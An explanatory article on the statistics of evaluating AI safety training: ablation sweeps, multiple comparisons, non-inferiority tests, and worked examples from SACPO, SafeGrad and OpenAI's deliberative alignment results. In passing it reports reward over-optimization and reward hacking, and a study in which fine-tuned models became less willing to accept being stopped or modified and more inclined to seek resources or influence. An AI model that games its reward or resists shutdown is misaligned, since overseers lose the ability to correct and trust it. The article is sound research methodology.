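The experiments provide little evidence about the test itself. In the 30 runs without a failure, every candidate passed the test, so the cautious training alone may explain the lack of failures. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama models under five increasingly strict harm limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result comes from a single run.

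A safety test of this kind loses its guarantee if a team responds to each failure by changing a setting, training again and repeating the test until a candidate passes. If ten successive candidates are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65 percent, even with fresh prompts each time. A team that wants ten attempts has to divide the allowed 10 percent chance of a false pass among them in advance, for example by testing each candidate at *δ* = 0.01.

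## What does an irregular ablation show?

Many ablations vary the amount of one component, such as the weight given to safety or the number of safety examples, to test whether it causes the method's result. If the model gets steadily safer as the amount increases, that is better evidence of causation than a single comparison, because few other explanations would produce the same pattern. The evidence is weaker if the component helps at one setting, hurts at the next and helps again at a third. Its effect might depend on something the researchers have not identified, or it might have no effect and the scores changed for other reasons. When the prompt set is small, chance alone can produce this irregular pattern.

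### How often chance reorders the settings

Suppose one setting has a true win rate 5 points higher than another, and a team tests both on 83 prompts with no ties. If the rates are near 50 percent, each has a standard error of 5.5 points, and their difference has a standard error of √2 × 5.5, or 7.8 points. The true gap is 0.64 standard errors, so the worse setting will score higher about 26 percent of the time. The table gives this probability for other gaps and prompt sets, assuming independent errors.

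| True gap | 83 prompts | 300 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40 percent | 31 percent | 19 percent |
| 5 points | 26 percent | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 points | 10 percent | under 1 percent | almost never |

Both settings answer the same prompts, so their errors are usually correlated, which reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the 26 percent falls to 18 percent.

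Scores can rank five settings in 120 orders. If no setting is better than another, all the orders are equally likely, and the scores will rise steadily from the first setting to the last once in 120 times. The best score will fall on one of the three middle settings 60 percent of the time. In 12 percent of cases, the scores will rise to a peak at one of those three and then fall, which looks like a real effect.

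A real effect often looks irregular too. If each of the five settings is truly 5 points better than the one before, a test on 83 prompts will put all five in the right order only about 21 percent of the time. That is still 25 times as often as it would happen by chance, so an orderly sweep is good evidence of a trend. An irregular sweep is weak evidence either way, because it happens 79 percent of the time with this steady effect and 99 percent with no effect.

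### The safety weight in SACPO

Each of SACPO's two training steps includes a penalty for moving away from its starting model. In the second step, usually the safety training, the penalty is *β*/*λ*, where *λ* is the weight given to safety. A smaller *β*/*λ* therefore means stronger safety training. Wachi and colleagues tried four values of *β*/*λ* with two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable.

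The table shows win rates against Alpaca-7B, first for harmlessness on the 83 safety prompts and then for helpfulness on the 129 benign prompts. The paper does not report ties separately.

| Training steps | *β*/*λ* = 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (DPO), safety (DPO) | 79.3 / 62.7 | 80.5 / 68.5 | 69.7 / 72.2 | 57.2 / 73.1 |
| Helpfulness (DPO), safety (KTO) | 45.4 / 49.8 | 49.1 / 47.9 | 53.0 / 55.6 | 52.4 / 66.0 |
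| Helpfulness (KTO), safety (DPO) | 85.6 / 59.5 | 78.9 / 72.5 | 73.0 / 68.1 | 67.6 / 73.4 |
| Safety (DPO), helpfulness (DPO) | 69.6 / 42.8 | 76.1 / 63.8 | 73.8 / 67.2 | 80.7 / 67.2 |

Wachi and colleagues plot helpfulness against harmlessness and describe the result as close to a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Each model's score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points on both measures, so the plot cannot reliably rank neighboring models. The positions of the models on the front are also partly due to luck, as with any model chosen for its high score.

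Several small irregularities in the table are well within this error. In the top row, harmlessness is 1.2 points lower at 0.01 than at 0.025, a difference of one prompt. In the third row, helpfulness dips by 4.4 points at 0.05, or about six prompts, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

Two other irregularities are too large for that explanation. One is the whole KTO safety row. Safety training with KTO barely changed the harmlessness win rate, which was 49.0 percent for the model trained only for helpfulness, while helpfulness fell from 79.2 percent to between 47.9 and 66.0. Wachi and colleagues "guess" that KTO is unsuitable for safety training and leave the reasons to future work. But they gave KTO the same learning rate, number of passes and penalties as DPO, and those settings may have been wrong for KTO.

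The other is the 0.01 setting in the bottom row, where safety training comes first. A light penalty in the second step should let the helpfulness training have the largest effect. Instead, helpfulness fell to 42.8 percent, from 60.5 percent after safety training alone. That is 21 points below the next setting, or about 3.5 standard errors. GPT-4 judged every answer three times, and the three harmlessness win rates at this setting had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, compared with 1.2 or less for every other harmlessness score. The model's answers may have partly broken down, which someone could check by reading them. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the language model could not represent the ideal solution well or that DPO did not reach it, but say they have no definitive explanation.

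According to the paper's theory, the order of the steps should not matter, and the result should depend only on the penalty attached to each goal. In the two rows that use only DPO, the first entry in the top row and the last entry in the bottom row have the same penalties, 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Their harmlessness win rates are 79.3 and 80.7 percent, and their helpfulness win rates are 62.7 and 67.2 percent, so they agree to within sampling error. The odd configuration has a penalty of 0.01 in both steps, and no model trained in the other order has the same penalties. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the order or the light penalties caused the drop.

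Wachi and colleagues describe the three rounds of judging as a significance test and conclude that the results support their claims "in a statistically meaningful manner". Their results table refers to "three random seeds", but the repetition measures only how consistently GPT-4 judges the same answers. They report a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the win rate of 80.5 percent, while the standard error from using 83 prompts is about 4.3 points. The repetition also does not measure the variation between training runs. Each training step took about an hour on their machine, so retraining all 16 configurations with a new seed would have taken about 19 hours.

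To its credit, the paper reports results for all four values of *β*/*λ* for every variant, including the bad ones. It does not state which prompts were used to choose *β*, so it does not show that *β* was chosen on the 83 test prompts.

They also averaged the parameters of two models, one trained only for helpfulness and one that had then been trained for safety. As the share of the safety-trained model rose from 25 to 50 to 75 percent, harmlessness rose from 54.5 to 65.1 to 76.8 percent and helpfulness fell from 79.8 to 78.7 to 76.4 percent. Each measure moved in only one direction, and variation between training runs could not disturb that order because averaging required no new training.

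### The number of safety examples in SafeGrad

A larger prompt set makes small irregularities easier to interpret. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. At each training step, their method compares the change that the customer's data would make with the change that a few trusted safety examples would make. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's change that works against safety. Yi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples and measured harmful answers on 1,000 prompts:

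| Safety examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 4.6 percent | 3.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.9 percent | 3.9 percent |

The rate falls and then rises slightly, but chance could easily explain this, so it is little evidence that more than 20 examples did some harm. The counts are 46, 35, 37, 39 and 39. If all five models had the same true rate and independent errors, counts would differ at least this much about 77 percent of the time.

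Yi and colleagues conclude that adding more than 20 examples brings no significant benefit. The data support this fairly well, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between 20 and 200 examples rules out a further reduction of more than about 1.3 points. The data do not show that 20 examples are better than 10 or 200. These findings apply only to the particular models tested, since the table gives no spread across training runs.

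Another ablation in the paper has a clear result. The method trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word. With 10 examples, the rate was 4.6 percent with this method and 31.5 percent when Yi and colleagues trained the model to imitate written refusals instead.

They also varied the weight on safety from 0.5 to 100 and report "a clear trade-off". The rate of harmful answers fell from 4.4 percent to a low of 3.4, while accuracy on the customer's task fell from 93.92 to 92.78 percent. These are differences of 10 prompts out of 1,000 and 10 test items out of 872, each about one standard error. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might show that nearly all the changes went in one direction, but without one the trade-off is plausible rather than clear.

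### Effects that really do rise and then fall

A peak in the middle of a sweep can be real. In RLHF, a learned reward model scores answers, and its scores are partly wrong. Mild training against it mostly favors answers people would also like. Stronger training increasingly favors answers the reward model overrates, so true quality rises and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

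Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. In one set of experiments, they generated *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the proxy. The gold model's score for the chosen answers followed this curve:

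gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers are from the original model's usual answers, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000. They call this "a true advance prediction", because the formula could have failed on the new data.

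DPO trains without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimization in DPO and similar methods too. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimization could therefore explain SACPO's odd setting, where light penalties in both steps let the model move far from the original, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

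Repeated training runs help separate a real peak from a lucky score. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put small models through four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences in each round. They used eight seeds for all but one setup. Over-optimization generally shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth in every setup.

Testing more closely spaced settings also helps show whether a peak is real. Settings close to a real peak should also score well, whereas chance can raise one setting's score without affecting its neighbors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and measured the gold score at closely spaced values of *n* up to 8,192. Neighboring values of *n* use mostly the same answers, so the curves would look smooth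 even if they were somewhat wrong. A smooth curve across separately trained models would be stronger evidence.

Testing on fresh prompts is often the easiest check. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the setting that came first on the old prompts has only a one in five chance of coming first again. However, this test cannot determine whether a setting did well because of a lucky training run.

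The shape of the curve is another clue. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about choosing the best of *n* answers and related methods. According to the theorem, true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as pressure on the proxy increases. This is too broad as stated, because the curve can turn several times if true quality rises and falls repeatedly among the highest proxy scores. The theorem does hold for best-of-*n* if true quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, and in that case over-optimization produces one peak but not a zigzag.

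Researchers can also predict a whole sweep before they train anything. Huang and colleagues collected 128 answers from the original model to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them for helpfulness and safety. For any safety weight, they could calculate from theory how much more often the ideal trained model would give each answer, then reweight the answers accordingly to predict the average safety score. They then trained models with eight safety margins, and the measured improvements, plotted with 95 percent intervals, matched the predicted curve well. Because the same learned harm model produced both the predictions and the measurements, the match supports their account of the training but not the harm model's accuracy.

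### Methods from dose-finding trials

Drug developers have the same problem when they test several doses to learn whether a drug works and how much to give. If they picked the best dose by eye, they would often pick one that did well by chance, so they use tests that take all the doses into account.

A trend test checks whether the response generally rises with the dose, even if the responses at neighboring doses are out of order. Dunnett's test, which Charles Dunnett published in 1955, compares each dose with one control group and requires a larger difference for significance when there are more doses. With four doses and large samples, a difference must exceed about 2.44 standard errors, instead of 1.96 for a single comparison.

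MCP-Mod, which Frank Bretz and colleagues proposed in 2005, combines multiple comparisons with curve fitting:

1. Before the trial, the researchers name several plausible curves, such as a steady rise, a rise to a plateau, and a rise followed by a fall.
2. For each curve, they calculate the weights for the dose groups that would best detect it.
3. After the trial, they apply each set of weights to the results and compare the largest test statistic with a threshold that allows for having tried several curves.
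4. If it passes, they fit one or more of the successful curves and use them to choose a dose.

SACPO's top row can serve as an example, with the model trained only for helpfulness as the zero dose. As the safety weight increases, the harmlessness win rates are 49.0, 57.2, 69.7, 80.5 and 79.3 percent. For a steady rise, the weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each win rate by its weight and adding the results gives 83.9. The average win rate is 67 percent, so each score has a standard error of about 5.2 points, and the sum has a standard error of 5.2 × √10, or 16.3. The test statistic is 83.9/16.3, or 5.1. The same calculation for two other curves gives nearly the same result:

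| Candidate curve | Expected pattern | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.1 |
| Rise to a plateau | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 5.3 |
| Rise, then fall | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 5.1 |

The threshold for three curves is below 2.4, so the safety weight clearly has an effect. If the true scores of separate training runs also vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the statistic for a steady rise is still 4.4. But the three curves fit about equally well, so these data cannot show whether safety keeps rising, levels off or starts to fall at the strongest setting. Anyone who called 0.025 the best value for safety would be going beyond the evidence. (A real MCP-Mod analysis would have named the curves before the experiment.)

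Dunnett's test shows which settings differ from no safety training. The lightest setting is 1.1 standard errors above the control, which is not significant, and the other three are between 2.8 and 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues compared curves in a similar way. They derived from theory how the peak score should grow with the amount of preference data, then tested that curve against three others, adjusting the *p*-values for multiple comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, with noiseless preferences, they decisively rejected two of the three. They could not distinguish their own curve from the third, a plain logarithm (*p* = 1.000 after adjustment), even with up to 300,000 preference pairs in the training data.

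### Significant at one setting but not at the next

Researchers often describe an ablation by listing which settings gave a significant improvement, but this does not test whether the settings differ from each other. In SACPO's top row, the harmlessness win rate at 0.05 is 69.7 percent, which is significantly above 50 percent (*p* < 0.001). At 0.1, it is 57.2 percent, which is not significantly above 50 percent (*p* = 0.19). The two rates differ by 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 7.4 if the errors are independent. That gives a *p* of 0.09, so this comparison alone does not establish that the settings differ.

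Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained the mistake in their 2006 paper *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the larger estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, so the studies are quite compatible.

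In the extreme case, one setting beats the older model on 51 of 83 prompts and another beats it on 50, with no ties. Only the first is significantly better than the older model, although the two settings differ by only one win. To show that a component works at one setting and not at another, researchers have to test the difference between the two settings directly.

### Explaining the pattern afterward

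A plausible explanation for an irregular result is usually easy to find. In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting such an explanation as if it had been the hypothesis all along. A researcher who predicts the order of five settings in advance has a 1 in 120 chance of being right by luck, whereas an explanation written afterward is certain to fit because the researcher already knows the order. The same data therefore cannot test that explanation, and readers who do not know it was written after the results will give it too much credit.

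Kerr objected to presenting after-the-fact explanations as predictions, not to forming them, since surprising data are a good source of new ideas. Wachi and colleagues labeled their explanations as guesses, so they did not HARK. Yi and colleagues are more definite about why imitating refusals did so much worse with few examples. They write that the gap "stems from the quality of the learning signal", because matching all the original model's probabilities gives the model being trained more to learn from than a few refusals do. The ablation establishes the gap but does not test that explanation against others.

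Two experiments could test what caused the drop in helpfulness in SACPO's odd configuration. If light penalties caused it, a model trained for helpfulness first, with a penalty of 0.01 in both steps, should lose helpfulness too. If the order of the steps caused it, that model should stay helpful. If one bad training run caused it, retraining the original configuration with another seed should make the drop disappear. The two experiments would take about four hours on Wachi and colleagues' machine.

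## How should many comparisons, and claims of no loss in helpfulness, be judged?

The more comparisons a results table contains, the more likely it is to include a false finding by chance, as with a sweep of settings. For their Llama model, Chittepu and colleagues compare the untrained model, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF in all three pairings, once on the 83 safety prompts and twice on another 100, which gives nine results. A chart of eight harm categories brings the total to 17, and the results for Qwen bring it above 20.

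Suppose 20 comparisons involve no real difference and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a significant result. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. The chance of at least one false positive that favors the new method is 40 percent. Both chances of a false positive are lower when the tests share prompts.

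Kaplan's October 2026 study of fine-tuned models shows the effect in real data. Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer the same questions twice, then compared the two sets of answers. Both sets came from the same model, so any difference was due to chance. On the questions about taking extra resources or influence, 2 of the 40 comparisons (5 percent) were significant.

### Three corrections on one list of *p*-values

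A family is a set of statistical tests that are judged together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant, counting the share as zero when no results are declared significant.

Suppose a team compares a new method with an old one in eight harm categories and gets the *p*-values in the table. The other columns give the thresholds that three common corrections apply at the 5 percent level.

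| Rank | *p* | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

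Without any correction, five results are significant.

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only the first result passes.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest *p*-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests not yet passed, so the threshold rises after each success. It stops at the first failure. Two results pass.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** multiplies 0.05 by the rank and divides by the number of tests. It finds the last result in the list that is below its threshold and accepts that one and everything above it. Four results pass.

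Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent, however the tests are correlated. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, so there is rarely a reason to prefer Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg limits only the false discovery rate, and its guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively correlated. It suits exploratory work where a few false positives matter little, such as choosing which of 50 harm categories to examine more closely, but Holm is the right choice for a headline claim.

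Only the helpfulness gain for Qwen (*p* = 0.003) remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. The gain for Llama (*p* = 0.009) just misses the threshold of 0.0083. Both gains remain significant under the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections.

The choice of family, meaning the set of comparisons corrected together, can change which results count as significant. Six of the nine Llama results are comparisons with the untrained model, and all six have tiny *p*-values. If Chittepu and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all nine, the best of the three comparisons between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF would need a *p* below 0.039. In a family of just those three, it would need a *p* below 0.017. A team should leave out comparisons whose outcome is obvious in advance, because including them makes the test more lenient for the close ones.

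### One primary outcome

Drug companies avoid most of this arithmetic by deciding in advance which result counts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the usual arrangement in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), where endpoints are the outcomes a trial measures, such as survival. Primary endpoints determine whether the trial succeeded. Secondary endpoints can support further claims, but only after success on the primary ones. Exploratory endpoints need no correction because they aren't used to draw conclusions. A trial with one primary endpoint has only one way to succeed, so that result needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

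The primary outcome has to be specific enough that nobody can redefine it later. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the latest CONSORT checklist for reporting randomized trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state what they measured, with which instrument and at what time point, how they expressed each participant's result, and how they combined the results. In a safety paper, the primary outcome might be the share of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts that the model answers harmfully after training step 300, according to a named judge with published instructions. If the judge or the step were left open, the team could choose among several results.

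Medical trials do not always follow the field's own advice. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends a single primary outcome but notes that up to 38 percent of trials define several. According to *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials*, a typical trial in that field reported eight clinical outcomes, and 67 percent of the trials clearly named one as primary.

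A team with several important questions can test them in a fixed order, each at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first failure. It might start with plain harmful requests, then move to disguised ones, and then to over-refusal. No correction is necessary because a later test counts only if all the earlier ones succeeded. But a bad order can prevent a team from claiming a strong result. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a *p* of 0.59 and the second a *p* of 0.001, so the company cannot claim the second, although it could have with a Bonferroni correction.

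Another option is to combine several outcomes into one. Heart trials often count the first heart attack, stroke or death as a single composite event. The FDA warns that a treatment may mainly affect the least serious component. In one kidney trial it cites, 52 percent of first events were a doubling of a blood marker and 29 percent were deaths. An overall attack success rate is also a composite, so it could fall because a model writes fewer insults, even if the model also gives more help with weapons. Readers therefore need the results for each harm category, although the team should not count each category as a separate success.

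### Subgroups as leads to test again

Harm categories resemble the subgroups in a drug trial, such as older and younger patients. Hopewell and colleagues warn that subgroup differences found after looking at the data are especially likely to disappear in later studies. They ask researchers to say which subgroup analyses they planned and to test directly whether the effect differs between subgroups.

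Kaplan's October study followed up its subgroup findings well. In a preliminary run, a model trained on harmful medical advice showed no clear change in its overall score across seven kinds of behavior, but two of the seven stood out. The model was about 18 points less likely to turn down extra resources or influence, and about 16 points less likely to accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan treated both as leads, wrote new questions for them and ran the comparison again. The first drop shrank to 12 points but remained clear, while the second shrank to about 3 points, which Kaplan calls only suggestive. Reporting only the preliminary run would have overstated the first effect by half and the second roughly fivefold.

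### The case against routine correction

In a 1990 article, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that corrections guard against a situation few scientists believe in, where chance explains every result at once. Corrections also cause tests to miss more real effects, because they make the threshold stricter. If a single test has 80 percent power, applying Bonferroni to 20 such tests reduces the power of each to about 41 percent.

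Missing a real effect is especially serious when the effect is a harm. A team that checks 20 categories for harm from its new method should prefer a false alarm to a miss, since it can retest any suspicious category on fresh prompts. Correcting those tests for multiple comparisons would make harm harder to detect, so the method would look safer.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima offered a different solution in their 2012 paper *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*. They recommend a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each one toward their average. In a simple version with equally precise estimates, the adjustment is:

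adjusted estimate = average + [τ²/(τ² + *s*²)] × (estimate − average)

Here *s* is the standard error of each estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Suppose a method reduces harmful answers by 5 points on average across eight categories, but by 20 points in one of them. If *s* is 6 points and τ is 3, the fraction is 9/45, or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate for that category is 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 8 points. The multilevel model therefore corrects the exaggerated estimate, whereas a Bonferroni correction would leave it at 20 points and only raise the threshold for significance.

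The method works best with many similar effects, such as effects across harm categories or across models of the same kind. With only eight categories, the data give a rough estimate of τ at best. The method helps little with two unrelated outcomes, such as harmfulness and skill at mathematics, because there is no reason to expect the effects on them to be similar.

Some medical researchers also reject routine correction. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* argues that multiple outcomes are typically no threat if researchers register them in advance, use one measure for each and report them all. It adds that keeping the list of outcomes very short would stop researchers from learning about effects that matter to decision makers. The debate is far from settled. In *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, the economists Niehaus,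 Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) welcomed the FDA's guidance in an area they called "quite confused (and confusing!)".

Specifying the claim resolves much of the disagreement about whether to correct for multiple comparisons. If a paper reports results on five prompt sets and draws a separate conclusion about each, readers can judge each result individually. But if the paper would have claimed "our method is safer" after a significant result on any one of the five, it had five chances to make that claim and needs a correction. Rothman's argument also depends on readers seeing every comparison, so it doesn't support a team that runs 20 and publishes the best three.

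### Claiming two improvements at once

Papers on safety training often claim that a method reduces both harmful answers and over-refusal. That claim requires two successful tests, and each can use the ordinary 5 percent threshold. If the claim is false, at least one measure did not improve, and the test of that measure would have to succeed by chance. This happens at most 2.5 percent of the time in the favorable direction, and requiring the other test to succeed as well cannot make a false claim more likely.

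The FDA calls such outcomes co-primary endpoints. For example, a company can show that a migraine drug works by demonstrating that it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both lowers power. If each of two independent tests has 80 percent power, both will succeed only 64 percent of the time, so each needs about 90 percent power for a combined 80 percent. The FDA has rejected suggestions to make up for this by loosening each significance threshold to 6 or 7 percent.

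The *p*-value for a claim that two measures both improved is the larger of their two *p*-values. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that HC-RLHF improves both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF. On the 100 test prompts, the larger *p*-value is the one for harmlessness, at 0.06 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen. The judge's verdicts therefore establish that helpfulness improved, but not that both did.

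### The deliberative alignment results

OpenAI made a joint claim of this kind in its 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The paper reported that reasoning models such as o1 gave fewer harmful answers than the best existing models and also refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues tested whether the public data alone could support this. They compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

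| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge: harmful requests handled safely | 274 of 313 (87.5 percent) | 247 of 313 (78.9 percent) | 0.004 |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 (92.8 percent) | 222 of 250 (88.8 percent) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92 percent | 90 percent | 0.38 |

With the automated judge, o1 is significantly safer, but the difference in over-refusal could easily be due to chance. The claim requires both differences to be real, so its *p*-value is 0.12. An unpaired test would need about 800 prompts to detect a true difference of 4 points at these rates with 80 percent power.

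The human labels, which OpenAI reported in an appendix, also weaken the safety half of the claim. The automated judge underestimated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5, and this difference accounts for most of the apparent gap between the models.

Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring a published figure in pixels. Their estimates for o1 agree well with the numbers in a table OpenAI published, so large errors are unlikely. A bigger limitation is that they compared the totals as if the two models had answered different prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude also failed on all 18 of o1's prompts, a prompt-by-prompt test would give a *p* of 0.002. With no overlap, it would give about 0.18. The result would be significant if the models shared at least 13 of those 18 failures. That is possible, since XSTest contains a few questions that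 are difficult for many models, but the published totals don't show how many failures the two models shared.

For the human labels, a paired test would probably not make the difference between o1 and Claude significant. The percentages correspond to roughly 25 failures for o1 and 31 for Claude, so the difference would be significant only if Claude also failed on nearly all the items that o1 failed.

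Beyer and colleagues describe the findings of OpenAI's paper as "sound and well-supported", but only because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers cannot rerun those tests, and they normally compare their own methods on the public datasets.

The public data can support the weaker claim that o1 is not much worse than Claude at answering harmless requests, which is all that many developers need to know. The 95 percent interval for the difference on XSTest runs from about 1 point in Claude's favor to 9 points in o1's.

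### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Many papers claim that a method makes a model safer without making it less helpful, and support the claim about helpfulness with a test that found no significant difference. But a test can also find no significant difference because it used too few prompts to detect one. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 90 percent of 250 harmless requests. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/250), or 2.7 points, so the difference is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The new model's true rate could be 5 points lower than the old model's, which would mean it refuses about 50 percent more harmless requests.

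If the true rate had fallen from 90 to 86 percent, this test would detect the drop only about 28 percent of the time. The other 72 percent of the time, the team could truthfully report no significant loss. Using fewer prompts makes that result even more likely. With 50 prompts, the uncertainty is about 12 points either way. Accepting such a result as evidence of no loss therefore gives teams an incentive to collect less data.

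### Testing for an acceptable loss

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, then assumes that the new method is worse by at least that margin and tests whether the data contradict this. In practice, the researcher calculates the 95 percent interval for the difference and checks that its lower end is above minus the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes and an interval from −7 to +6 fails, although neither shows a significant drop.

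An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small in both directions. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain that large. Each uses a 5 percent threshold, so passing both is the same as having the 90 percent interval lie entirely within the margin on both sides. Equivalence suits a change that should leave behavior alone, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. For helpfulness after safety training, non-inferiority is usually the right test, because nobody would object to a gain.

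If two models truly answer the same share *p* of harmless requests, the number of prompts that a non-inferiority test needs for 80 percent power is:

*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/margin²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The table gives the result for *p* = 90 percent. The last column assumes a paired comparison in which the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, so they differ on 9 percent of prompts.

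| Margin | Prompts, unpaired | Prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 142 | 71 |
| 5 points | 565 | 283 |
| 3 points | 1,568 | 784 |
| 2 points | 3,528 | 1,764 |

An equivalence test needs about 9 percent more prompts. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts are therefore enough to test a margin of about 7.5 points without pairing, or a little over 5 points with pairing. Over-refusal tests are cheap enough for most teams to use 1,000 or 2,000 prompts. Fewer are needed if the new method is actually a little more helpful than the old one.

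The margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss of helpfulness, should depend on how the model will be used, because no formula can determine it. It also has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, since a team could otherwise pick a number just beyond the end of its confidence interval. In drug trials, the margin usually depends on how much the established drug improves on a placebo, to prevent a useless drug from being called "non-inferior". A safety team can apply the same reasoning to harmful answers. If the old method lowered their rate from 50 to 5 percent, a replacement within a margin of 3 points would keep nearly all of that benefit. If the rate under the old method is 1 percent, the same margin would allow four times as many harmful answers.

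Small accepted losses can also add up. If five successive versions are each 2 points less helpful than the one before, each could pass a test with a margin of 3 points even though the total loss would be 10 points. Comparing every version with the same original model prevents this.

A paper on a new safety method could combine these tools by using two co-primary outcomes, a significant reduction in harmful answers and non-inferiority on harmless requests. If both succeed, the team can then test whether the method also reduces over-refusal. Testing one outcome for non-inferiority and then for superiority requires no correction for multiple comparisons if no other tests follow, but the FDA recommends a correction for designs that branch into further outcomes.

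### Checking that the test can find a loss

Poor measurement can make it easier to show that two models are equivalent, even though it usually makes a real improvement harder to show. For example, a judge that gives every answer seven out of seven would rate all models as equally helpful. A claim of no loss therefore needs evidence that the test would have detected a real loss.

The most complete example comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a September study of whether ways of running models more cheaply make their answers worse. Kaplan used 220 prompts and a judge model that rated answers from 1 to 7, and chose a margin of 0.3 points before the run. The study included two kinds of check:

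- **Null tests** compare things that should not differ. The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and the second set of answers scored 0.05 points lower than the first, with an interval that included zero. Another null test used a faster method of generating text that provably gives the same distribution of answers. During development, it exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.
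- **Positive controls** are changes that the researcher already knows to be harmful. Kaplan included two shortcuts that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. The judge detected both and put them in the right order, although the losses were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems.

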